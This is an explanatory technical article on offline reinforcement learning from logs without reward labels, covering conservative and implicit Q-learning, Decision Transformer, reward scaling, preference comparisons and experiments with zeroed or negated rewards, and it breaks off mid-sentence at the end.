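# Offline reinforcement learning without reward labels, and why human preferences are hard to turn into a reward

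## Background: learning from a fixed record of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a sequence of decisions, its surroundings change in response, and it learns to collect more of a numerical reward. The program usually learns by trial and error in a game, a simulator or the real world. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed dataset of past behaviour. Standard algorithms need a reward for every step in the dataset. Many real datasets have no rewards, and often the best available signal is a person's judgement that one piece of behaviour was better than another.

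### The vocabulary, with a robot and a cup

Suppose a kitchen robot carries cups of coffee from a counter to a table, and its owner has kept a log of every past delivery. A *state*, $s$, is the situation at one moment, including where the arm and cup are and how full the cup is. An *action*, $a$, is what the robot does next, such as moving the gripper five centimetres to the left. A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete delivery, and a *segment* is a shorter piece cut from it. Most of the theory assumes that the task is a *Markov decision process*, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

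The *reward*, $r$, is a number for a single step. The owner might choose 1 for the step on which the cup comes to rest on the table and 0 for every other step. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, that reinforcement learning relies on the user to define a reward that brings out the desired behaviour.

What the robot should maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards from some step $t$ onward, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

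$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Murphy gives an example in which $\gamma$ is 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for $0.99^{15}$, or about 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps counts for about 0.84, so discounting favours the quicker delivery. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end.

Two further quantities turn returns into something a program can act on:

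$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,]$$

$V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the robot follows $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$, whether or not $\pi$ would choose it, and then follows $\pi$. $Q$ is more useful for control because the robot can choose an action by comparing $Q$ values, which it cannot do with $V$ alone.

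$Q$ also has a recursive form. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ picks there. Many algorithms learn $Q$ by using this equation as a training target. They add the reward from a recorded step to the current estimate for the next step, then move the estimate for $(s,a)$ toward the total. This is why they need a reward label on each step, and why they have trouble when $a'$ is an action missing from the record.

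### Learning from the log alone

An ordinary offline dataset, in the form that *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) gives, is a set of tuples $(s, a, r, s')$. One record from the cup log might look like this:

| State $s$ | Action $a$ | Reward $r$ | Next state $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup in gripper, 10 cm above the table | lower the arm 10 cm | 1 | cup upright on the table |

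The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recorded actions, such as an older controller, a person with a joystick, or a mixture of sources. The learning algorithm may have no information about this policy beyond the log.

Learning from a fixed record avoids the harm that trial and error can do. The cup robot would break crockery and perhaps scald a guest while it learned, and the risks are more serious in medicine. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, judge that letting a partially trained policy treat patients would be out of the question, whereas hospitals already hold treatment histories that include the physicians' decisions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add that a simulator often can't solve the problem. Where patients, students or customers are part of the environment, nobody has an accurate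 model of how they will respond, so any experiments would have to be done in the real environment. Logging the normal operation of a clinic or a shop harms nobody because it changes no decisions.

A more ordinary motive is also to reuse old records. Levine and colleagues imagine a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could probably learn to make an onion and carrot soup from those records without any new practice.

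The simplest way to learn from a log is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state and uses no rewards. This can work well if an expert produced the log, but a policy cloned from a mediocre demonstrator inherits the demonstrator's faults. Small copying errors also compound, because a slightly wrong movement puts the robot in a state that the log does not contain, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong too. Levine and colleagues cite a result showing that, even when every recorded action is optimal, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$, where $H$ is the length of the task and $\epsilon$ is the error rate on states like those in the log. For a delivery of 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that term is 4 mistakes. If the robot could practise and receive corrections in the states it actually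 reaches, the term would be $H\epsilon$, or 0.2. These are worst cases, and cloned policies often do better in practice.

### Actions that nobody recorded

To do better than the recorded behaviour, a policy must at some point take an action that is not in the log. The learner then has to estimate the value of that action without data on its consequences, and standard methods tend to overestimate it.

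Suppose the cup is at the edge of the counter. In the log, the robot slides it carefully onto a tray, an action worth 0.86. Twenty other actions, all different throws, never occur in the log. Each would break the cup and is worth 0. A neural network trained on the log will still output a value for every throw, because it outputs a value for any input. Suppose these estimates are spread evenly and independently between −1 and 1. They are correct on average, but the highest of the twenty averages about 0.9, so a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will usually throw the cup.

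The error then spreads to earlier steps. When the algorithm updates the step before this one, its training target includes the value of the best-looking next action, so it uses $0.99 \times 0.9$, about 0.89, when the correct figure is 0.85. That inflated value raises the target for the step before it, and so on back to the start of the delivery. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would try a throw and break a cup, and the estimate would come down. An offline algorithm can't try the throw, so the error remains.

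Levine and colleagues give an example in which a standard algorithm learned to control a simulated running robot from fixed data. The policy's true return rose and then fell sharply as training continued. This resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises a small dataset, but enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the fall.

Overestimation does more harm when the log covers a narrower range of actions. If the behaviour policy chose its actions uniformly at random, no action lies outside the data, and Levine and colleagues note that standard algorithms can do very well on such logs. They also describe a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts with a fairly conventional method, although further practice on the real robot improved it considerably. Logs from careful human operators are narrow because these operators rarely do anything unusual.

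Most remedies keep the learner close to what the log supports. *SMAC* (2026) lists the usual ones: train the policy to produce actions close to the recorded ones, keep unrecorded actions out of the training target, or use *pessimism*, which means assigning low value to whatever the data do not support. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, describes pessimism as a penalty on poorly covered state-action pairs, which can be implemented by replacing each estimated value with a lower bound. In the cup example, the log contains the careful slide hundreds of times, so its value might be known to within 0.05. The throws never appear in the log, so with rewards of 0 and 1 they could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Pessimism ranks the actions by their lower bounds, which are 0.81 for the slide and 0 for every throw.

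This safety has a price. The penalty falls just as heavily on an excellent shortcut that nobody happened to try.

### What the log has to contain

The quality of the policy the learner can find therefore depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the dataset contains what a target policy would do. The strictest coverage condition requires data on everything that any policy might do, which for the cup robot would include every way of dropping a cup. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how later work relaxed this condition. The data may only need to cover the states and actions that the target policy itself visits, with pessimism keeping the learner away from the rest. A log that contains the states and actions of one good delivery can then be enough, even if it has no data on bad ones.

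A log can cover single steps well but whole trajectories very poorly. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a problem that has one state and two actions, and a log in which the actions were chosen at random. If the log holds 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps each, it contains each action about 10,000 times, which is excellent coverage of state-action pairs. But there are $2^{20}$, or just over a million, possible sequences of 20 actions, so any particular one is almost certainly missing. A method that uses states can join the start of one trajectory to the end of another, but a method that treats each trajectory as an indivisible whole cannot, so it needs far more data. This matters when the feedback is about whole trajectories, as human comparisons often are.

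### Logs without rewards

So far we have assumed that each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in the record includes a reward $r$. That is reasonable for a computer game, because the program can read the game's score. Stanford's *Conservative Offline RL and Reward Learning*, a set of course slides, contrasts games with robotics, dialogue and driving, where no such score exists and engineers often substitute a proxy. A robot's log holds camera images and joint positions, and a clinic's log holds symptoms, test results and treatments. A sales conversation may end in a purchase, which is an outcome for the whole conversation, but the transcript doesn't include a value for each sentence.

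People can add rewards to a log after it is recorded, but doing so takes work. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, write that rewards are "seldom available in practice" and laborious to engineer. They compare two ways of annotating a log. Marking every step gives a precise signal but takes a lot of work. Marking a whole episode as a success is much easier but doesn't show when the success occurred. Their datasets contain about 8,000 episodes for each of four robot-arm tasks, with up to 400 steps per episode, or as many as 3.2 million steps per task. They used step-by-step labels for only 16 to 47 episodes per task. Even those labels came from the simulator's own check of whether the arm had solved the task, which isn't available for a real arm in a real kitchen.

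The alternative is to show a person two pieces of behaviour and ask which is better. Stanford's slides argue that such relative judgements are easier to give than an answer to "how good is this?". The dataset then consists of many tuples $(s, a, s')$, with the reward column gone, plus a small number of *preference labels*. A reward-free record is simply the earlier one with a gap:

| State $s$ | Action $a$ | Next state $s'$ |
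|---|---|---|
| cup in gripper, 10 cm above the table | lower the arm 10 cm | cup upright on the table |

A preference label concerns something longer than a step:

| Delivery A | Delivery B | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| cup carried level, on the table after 17 steps | cup carried at a tilt, coffee spilled, on the table after 15 steps | A is better |

The label ranks the clean delivery, A, above the messy one, B, which the owner's original reward did not. That reward gave 1 for arrival and did not penalise spills, so with the discount of 0.99 it scored the messy delivery at 0.86 and the clean one at 0.84. But the label doesn't show how much better A was or which of B's 15 steps was at fault, and a thousand deliveries might come with only one or two hundred such comparisons. Turning these comparisons into a numerical reward requires a further assumption, most often the Bradley-Terry model,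 in which the probability of each judgement depends on the difference between hidden scores.

Two questions remain. The first is whether a method that normally needs a numerical reward at every step can work without one. Behaviour cloning does, but it makes no attempt to distinguish good recorded behaviour from bad. The second is whether anyone can obtain a number that represents what people judge better, so that an algorithm that maximises it over thousands of deliveries ends up with the ones people would have chosen.

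## Where offline algorithms use the reward number

Offline algorithms use the reward in one of two places. Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning put each step's reward into the training target for $Q$. Advantage-weighted regression and Decision Transformer sum the rewards along a recorded trajectory and use the total. In the formulas below, a box marks the reward and $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset.

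### Conservative Q-learning

Pessimism needs some way of marking down actions that the log does not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\boxed{r}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\hat Q(s',a')]-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

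The squared term is the ordinary update for $Q$. The part before its minus sign is the training target, called the *Bellman target*, and $\hat Q$ is the previous estimate of $Q$. The term in front is the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The distribution $\mu$ favours actions with high current estimates. The penalty lowers $Q$ on those actions and raises it on the recorded ones. In the cup example, it lowers the estimates for the throws that were inflated, and no data counteract this, so those estimates keep falling until the careful slide ranks above the throws.

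The penalty also affects actions that are merely rare. If $Q$ is a plain lookup table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the behaviour policy took that action. Suppose the log shows the careful slide 90% of the time and a quick lift 10% of the time, and $\mu$ gives each a probability of one half. The quick lift then loses $4\alpha$ and the slide gains about $0.44\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the lift loses 0.4. If a safe arrival earns 1, that could rule out the lift even if it is clearly the better action. If a safe arrival earns 100, a loss of 0.4 hardly matters.

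### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid unrecorded actions altogether by never asking for their value. Their method learns $Q$ and $V$ together:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(\boxed{r}+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbf{1}(Q(s,a)<V(s))|\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\,\big]$$

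The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=0.5$, the second loss makes $V$ the average value of the recorded actions. With a larger $\tau$, the loss counts an error more heavily when $Q$ is above $V$, so $V$ moves up toward the best recorded action. Statisticians call this *expectile regression*. If a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 1, the loss is smallest when $V=\tau$, so $\tau=0.9$ gives $V=0.9$.

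Kostrikov and colleagues use a separate $V$ so that the lopsided loss only compares actions, while ordinary squared error in $L_Q$ averages over luck in the outcomes. If they had applied the lopsided loss directly to the Bellman target, a reckless throw that once happened to land upright would have raised the estimate.

The policy comes last, from a weighted form of behaviour cloning:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

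The *advantage*, $Q-V$, is how much better an action is than the state's baseline. With $\beta=0$, every recorded action gets the same weight and the method is plain cloning. With $\beta=3$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of about 4.5 and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets about 0.22, a ratio of 20 to 1. All of these weights depend on the reward, even though it appears only in $L_Q$.

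### Advantage-weighted regression

That imitation step is older than implicit Q-learning. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, used it with returns added up directly from the recorded trajectories:

$$V=\arg\min_V\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(G-V(s))^2\big],\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}(G-V(s))\Big)\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big],\qquad G=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\boxed{r_t}$$

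Here $\beta$ divides the advantage, whereas implicit Q-learning multiplies the advantage by $\beta$. The original algorithm collects new trajectories between rounds, but Peng and colleagues also ran it on fixed datasets.

An earlier method weighted each action by its return alone, so a clumsy move from an easy starting position could count for more than an excellent move from a hard one. Peng and colleagues found that subtracting $V$ brought a large improvement, and that purely summed returns worked somewhat worse than a blend of recorded rewards and the current estimate of $V$. A summed return is noisy because it includes everything that happened later. If the robot lifts the cup perfectly and then spills it ten steps later, the lift gets a low weight too.

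### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, dropped value functions and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict recorded actions. For continuous actions the loss is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\sum_t\big(a_t-f_\theta(\hat R_{\le t},\,s_{\le t},\,a_{<t})\big)^2,\qquad \hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\boxed{r_{t'}}$$

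The network $f_\theta$ takes recent states and actions as input, along with the *return-to-go* $\hat R_t$, the undiscounted sum of the rewards still to come in that trajectory. During training, the network learns which actions went with high or low returns. To use it, a person sets a target return, and the network produces actions that match it. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target, so the method also needs rewards while the robot is working, unless they all arrive at the end.

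The person also has to know how high a good return is. Chen and colleagues asked for 3,600 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and 50 on a reaching task. In the video game Qbert, they asked for about five times the best return in the dataset. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), which modifies the method, notes that users generally start from a number above the theoretical maximum.

Because Decision Transformer uses only the total reward, it tolerates badly timed rewards. Chen and colleagues moved all of a trajectory's reward to its final step. On one Hopper dataset, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100, conservative Q-learning fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer went from 107.6 to 107.3. One likely reason for conservative Q-learning's drop is that the delayed reward depends on the whole trajectory, but $Q$ takes only the current state and action as input.

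The same tolerance has a cost when the log contains no good trajectory to copy. In the Ant Maze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, and the logs for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes. The learner has to join pieces of bad ones. Kostrikov and colleagues compared methods on six of these datasets, with a total of 600 for expert-level scores on all of them:

| Method | Total on six maze datasets | Total on nine walking and running datasets |
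|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 100.2 | 466.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 112.2 | 672.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 303.6 | 698.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 378.0 | 692.4 |

The walking and running datasets include many near-optimal trajectories, and the three reward-based methods perform similarly on them. In the mazes, Decision Transformer barely beats cloning. It can sometimes join pieces of different trajectories. On a toy graph problem with an added preference for high returns, Chen and colleagues found that 15.8% of its generated paths were new combinations. But the Bellman target does this far more reliably because it passes value backward through any state that two trajectories share, which requires a reward on each step.

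### Text generation, and who supplied the numbers

The same machinery works on language. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, treat each *token*, a word or part of a word, as an action and the text so far, $h$, as the state. Their method, implicit language Q-learning, keeps the two losses of implicit Q-learning, with $\boxed{R(h,a)}$ in the Bellman target, and adds a small conservative penalty. It then adjusts a cloned language model at the moment of writing:

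$$\pi(a\mid h)\ \propto\ \pi_\beta(a\mid h)\,\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))\big)$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is a language model that imitates the dataset. Snell and colleagues preferred this approach to weighted imitation because the scores of weighted imitation varied about six times as much across settings.

In every experiment, the reward was zero until the end of a turn. A 20-token reply therefore has 19 zeros and one number that can differ from zero, which the Bellman target carries back to the earlier tokens. The numbers came from very different places:

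| Experiment | Reward | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Wordle, a word-guessing game | −1 for a wrong guess, 0 for the right one | the rules of the game |
| Visual Dialogue, asking questions to identify a hidden image | −1 per turn until the dialogue identifies the image well enough | a model that predicts the image from the dialogue |
| Visual Dialogue, no yes/no questions | a further −2 if the answer is exactly "yes" or "no" | string matching |
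| Visual Dialogue, stricter version | a further −2 if the answer contains a listed word such as "maybe" or "looks" | string matching with a list the researchers chose by hand |
| Reddit comments, toxicity | 0, −5 or −10 | OpenAI's toxicity filter |
| Reddit comments, real votes | 10 for a positive vote score, 0 for a negative one | Reddit users |
| Reddit comments, predicted votes | 10 or 0 | a classifier trained on held-out votes |

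Only the Reddit votes, from a dataset of 4 million comments, came directly from people judging the text. In the other experiments, a program could produce the reward number, so labelling a whole dataset took little effort.

The choice of label greatly affected behaviour. Snell and colleagues scored two Visual Dialogue agents under the rule against yes/no questions. The standard agent averaged −11.12, and the agent trained under that rule averaged −5.57. On Reddit, agents trained for votes averaged −5.00 on toxicity, the filter's score for a moderately toxic comment. A model that imitated Reddit averaged −3.51, so training for votes made the comments more toxic. The vote scores are weaker evidence. The agent trained on predicted votes scored a perfect 10, but the same classifier supplied its rewards and graded it.

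### Four requirements for the reward

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that every transition needs a reward. The zeros in the text experiments are real rewards, because the number at the end of the turn was meant to account for the whole turn. A blank in the cup log is a missing reward, so $r+\gamma V(s')$ cannot be computed, and filling the gap with zero means assuming that the step earned nothing. Methods that use only a trajectory's total reward are more flexible, because one outcome label per trajectory is enough.

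The algorithm also adds rewards across steps, so their relative sizes matter. Suppose the owner of the cup robot subtracts 0.1 for each step with the cup tilted and 1 for a spill. Without discounting, ten tilted steps lower the total reward as much as one spill, so the algorithm will accept a spill to avoid eleven tilted steps. The owner sets this trade-off by choosing the two numbers, perhaps without ever having thought about it. Labels such as "good", "fair" and "poor" rank the steps but don't specify how much better one is than another, so an algorithm can't add them.

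A given number must also mean the same thing in every trajectory. $V(s)$ is estimated from all the trajectories that pass through a state, and Decision Transformer uses the whole dataset to learn which actions go with a return of 50. If one person labelled Monday's deliveries generously and another labelled Tuesday's harshly, both methods would learn to copy Monday's deliveries. Snell and colleagues had this problem with Reddit votes, because vote counts depend heavily on the size of the forum. They kept only whether a comment's score was positive or negative, which made the forums comparable but removed the difference between a mildly popular comment and a very popular one.

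Finally, the reward scale has to suit the algorithm. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) shows that scores vary by many orders of magnitude across tasks, because reward sizes, reward frequency and episode lengths all differ.

### What multiplying every reward does

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number $k$, for example by measuring delivered coffee in millilitres instead of litres, does not change which policy is best. But it does change how much the reward counts inside the algorithms, relative to everything they balance against it.

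In implicit Q-learning, multiplying the rewards by $k$ also multiplies $Q$ and $V$ by $k$, so the exponent becomes $k\beta(Q-V)$. This has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $k$. With $\beta=3$, an advantage of 0.1 gives a weight of 1.35. The weight rises to 20 if the rewards are multiplied by 10, and to about $10^{13}$ if they are multiplied by 100. Kostrikov and colleagues cap the weights at 100, so when rewards are multiplied by 100, every action whose original advantage was above about 0.015 gets the same weight, and training no longer favors the much better of these actions over the slightly better ones. In advantage-weighted regression, where $\beta$ divides the advantage, multiplying the rewards by $k$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$.

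In conservative Q-learning, larger rewards weaken the pessimism. Kumar and colleagues prove that a basic form of their method maximises the return estimated from the logged data, minus $\alpha$ times a measure of distance from the behaviour policy. Multiplying rewards by $k$ multiplies the return but not the distance, which has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by $k$. The equivalence is only approximate for the version they mainly tested, because $\mu$ there depends on the size of $Q$. The $\alpha$ required by their guarantee against overestimation also grows in proportion to the largest possible reward.

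Practitioners handle this by tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a usual range of 1 to 10 for $\alpha$ and describes a way to adjust $\alpha$ automatically to control the gap between $Q$ on recorded and unrecorded actions. That gap is in units of reward, so someone still has to choose a number that suits the reward scale. Kostrikov and colleagues divide the rewards in their walking and running tasks by the difference between the best and worst returns in each dataset. One such recipe won't necessarily suit every algorithm, since *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that normalising rewards made conservative Q-learning worse.

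Decision Transformer still works when the rewards are rescaled, as long as the requested return is rescaled to match. If someone multiplies the Hopper rewards by 10 and still requests 3,600, the network will choose actions suited to a run that would have scored 360 on the original scale.

### What adding a constant does

Adding the same amount to every reward is safe in a task that never ends. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that adding $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward raises every value by $c$ and leaves all advantages unchanged. With $\gamma=0.99$, a bonus of 0.5 per step adds 50 to every value.

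Most recorded tasks do end, and then a longer trajectory collects the bonus more often. Suppose the robot has two routes from the same starting point. One takes 2 steps and succeeds, for a return of 1. The other takes 5 steps and fails, for a return of 0. Leaving discounting aside:

| Reward | 2-step success | 5-step failure |
|---|---|---|
| original | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 added to every step | 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 + 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 |

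The failed route now ranks above the successful one, as it would with any bonus above one third per step. If the two routes are equally common in the log and implicit Q-learning uses $\beta=3$, the original rewards give the first action of the successful route 20 times the weight of the failed route's first action. After the change, the failed route's first action gets about 4.5 times the weight of the successful one's. Padding the shorter, successful route with three idle steps that also earn 0.5 each would restore the order, with returns of 3.5 and 2.5, but the person adding the bonus has to know to do this.

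A constant can also leave the order alone and still have a large effect. The Ant Maze tasks pay 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and Kostrikov and colleagues subtract 1 from every reward, following advice from the dataset's creators. Suppose the robot reaches the goal on step $n$, the episode ends there and $\gamma=0.99$. The original return is $0.99^{\,n-1}$. After the subtraction, it is

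$$-\left(1+0.99+\cdots+0.99^{\,n-2}\right)=100\times0.99^{\,n-1}-100$$

Shorter routes are still better, but every difference between routes is now 100 times as large. Scaling rewards is the same as scaling $\beta$, so the $\beta=10$ that Kostrikov and colleagues used for the mazes would correspond to $\beta=1{,}000$ on the original rewards.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to starting the neural network from different initial values. A new network usually outputs values near zero. If every reward is 1 higher in a long task with $\gamma=0.99$, recorded actions end up with values about 100 higher, and unrecorded actions, which the network never trains on, tend to look poor by comparison. A positive shift therefore works as a crude form of pessimism, and the paper reports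 that it helped offline learning. A negative shift makes unrecorded actions look attractive, which is useful for exploration but risky when the learner can't test them. Implicit Q-learning is less exposed to that risk in the mazes because it never evaluates unrecorded actions.

### Recent algorithms

Newer methods mostly change the policy or the way they estimate value, and use the reward as before. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (October 2026) uses a *flow* policy, which produces an action by transforming random noise, but takes its values and advantages from implicit Q-learning. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) defines the same losses over transitions "labeled with a reward". Among sequence models, *Decision Titan* (2026), which aims to improve long-term memory, builds on Decision Transformer and its returns-to-go, and *Return-to-Go Is More Than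 a Number* (2026) still conditions on the sum of future rewards.

Researchers' choice of tests shows the same dependence on rewards. OGBench is a popular suite of simulated robot tasks whose designers intended it for learning to reach specified goals. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) instead uses versions with rewards, on 50 tasks, to make the suite compatible with standard offline algorithms. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same with 55 tasks, and so does *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which estimates the whole range of possible returns and not just the average. These papers report progress on learning from rewards that a simulator supplies, so their results offer little guidance for problems where no rewards are available.

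### Why a comparison doesn't fit into the target

Now suppose the owner of the cup robot has only the judgement that delivery A, with 17 steps, was better than delivery B, with 15. If the judgement reflects some hidden reward, it means that

$$\sum_{t\in A}\gamma^t r_t\ >\ \sum_{t\in B}\gamma^t r_t$$

This is one inequality with 32 unknown numbers. The Bellman target for a step of A requires one of those numbers, which the inequality doesn't determine. The training procedure also draws single transitions from the log, so an update for a step from A doesn't involve delivery B.

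Putting a reward of 1 on the last step of the winner and 0 on the last step of the loser makes a trajectory's reward depend on its opponent. If A beats B but loses to a third delivery, C, A's last step is labeled 1 in one comparison and 0 in the other. A model trained with squared error predicts the average, which is A's win rate. Suppose the owner compares A with three better deliveries and B with three that broke the cup. A gets 0 and B gets 1, although the owner prefers A. The algorithm then learns to spill the coffee, because the rewards are not comparable across trajectories.

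Win rates would rank whole deliveries more fairly with more comparisons and better-chosen opponents, but they still wouldn't measure how much better one delivery was than another on a scale that adds up over steps. To use a Bellman target, someone first has to estimate a reward for each step from the comparisons. The alternative is to replace the target with a loss that takes pairs of trajectories as input.

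## What happens when reward labels are missing or wrong

The simplest way to handle missing reward labels is to set them all to zero. Training still runs, although the labels carry no information about the task. On several standard benchmarks, the resulting policies score about as well as policies trained on the true rewards. This is mostly because of how people recorded those datasets, so it isn't good evidence that offline learning has little need for rewards.

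### Zeros and constants

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran this test on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets from simulated tasks. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained a policy with advantage-weighted regression. They then scored the policy with the true reward:

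| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Maze2D, small | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

The half-cheetah is a two-legged running robot, and its "medium" log comes from a partly trained controller. In Maze2D, a ball rolls around a maze. Its log records trips to random places, while the true reward is for getting close to one goal.

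With zero rewards, advantage-weighted regression turns into behaviour cloning. Every recorded return is 0, so the best fit for $V$ is 0 everywhere, and every advantage is 0 too. Each action then gets the weight $\exp(0)=1$, and the algorithm maximises the probability of the recorded actions. The cloned policy runs decently if the log contains decent running, but a policy cloned from random trips wanders about, and in the medium maze it did worse than a random policy.

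A constant reward has the same effect as zero reward if all trajectories from a state have the same number of steps left. Half-cheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, so scores in the constant and zero columns should both be close to those of plain cloning, and the 86-point gap between them is probably mostly chance. The true reward beat the constant by only 112 points. But hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so a longer episode collects a positive constant more times. The constant therefore favours staying upright, which may be why it beat zero on the hopper. Shin and colleagues describe this as the end of an episode leaking information.

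By their measure, uninformative rewards caused a serious loss on only 5 of 17 datasets. They concluded that rewards are unnecessary for logs of expert behaviour, but their half-cheetah result is weak support for this. On the expert log, the algorithm scored 468 with the true rewards, far below its 4,096 on the medium log, so it did badly regardless of the labels.

### Rewards that are wrong on purpose

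Cloning can't explain a policy that does much better than the behavior in its log. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found many such policies in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents with three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 on each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. They used 15 D4RL datasets and 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm does things such as opening doors and pressing buttons. The five algorithms were conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning, Decision Transformer, and two methods proven to be pessimistic, ATAC and PSPI.

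Some of Li and colleagues' D4RL results follow, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Before training on wrong rewards, they deleted the steps on which the hopper and the similar two-legged walker fell. The second column of scores shows the effect of that deletion alone.

| Dataset and algorithm | True | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random log, ATAC | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
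| Hopper, medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium, conservative Q-learning | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium, conservative Q-learning | 57.2 | n/a | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert, conservative Q-learning | 75.2 | n/a | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

The medium hopper log has an average score of 44.3, and a policy cloned from it scores 53.3. ATAC trained on the same log with negated rewards reached 91.5, even though those rewards penalise the hopper for staying upright and moving forward. In the random log, a typical episode lasts 22 steps before the robot falls, but ATAC with negated rewards stayed up for an average of 959 steps out of 1,000. Deleting the falls accounts for a good part of the gain on the random log, since it raised the score from 5.6 to 18.8 even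 with the true reward.

On Meta-World, ATAC and PSPI trained with wrong rewards generally succeeded at least as often as behavior cloning. Conservative Q-learning's results varied a lot from task to task. Its success rate on pressing a button was 88% with the true reward and 94% with the negated one, but on opening a door it fell from 82% to 0%.

### Why staying inside the log can be enough

If pessimism is strong enough, any path that leads out of the log looks worse than every path that stays inside, whatever the labels. Li and colleagues call this tendency the *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, given a possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

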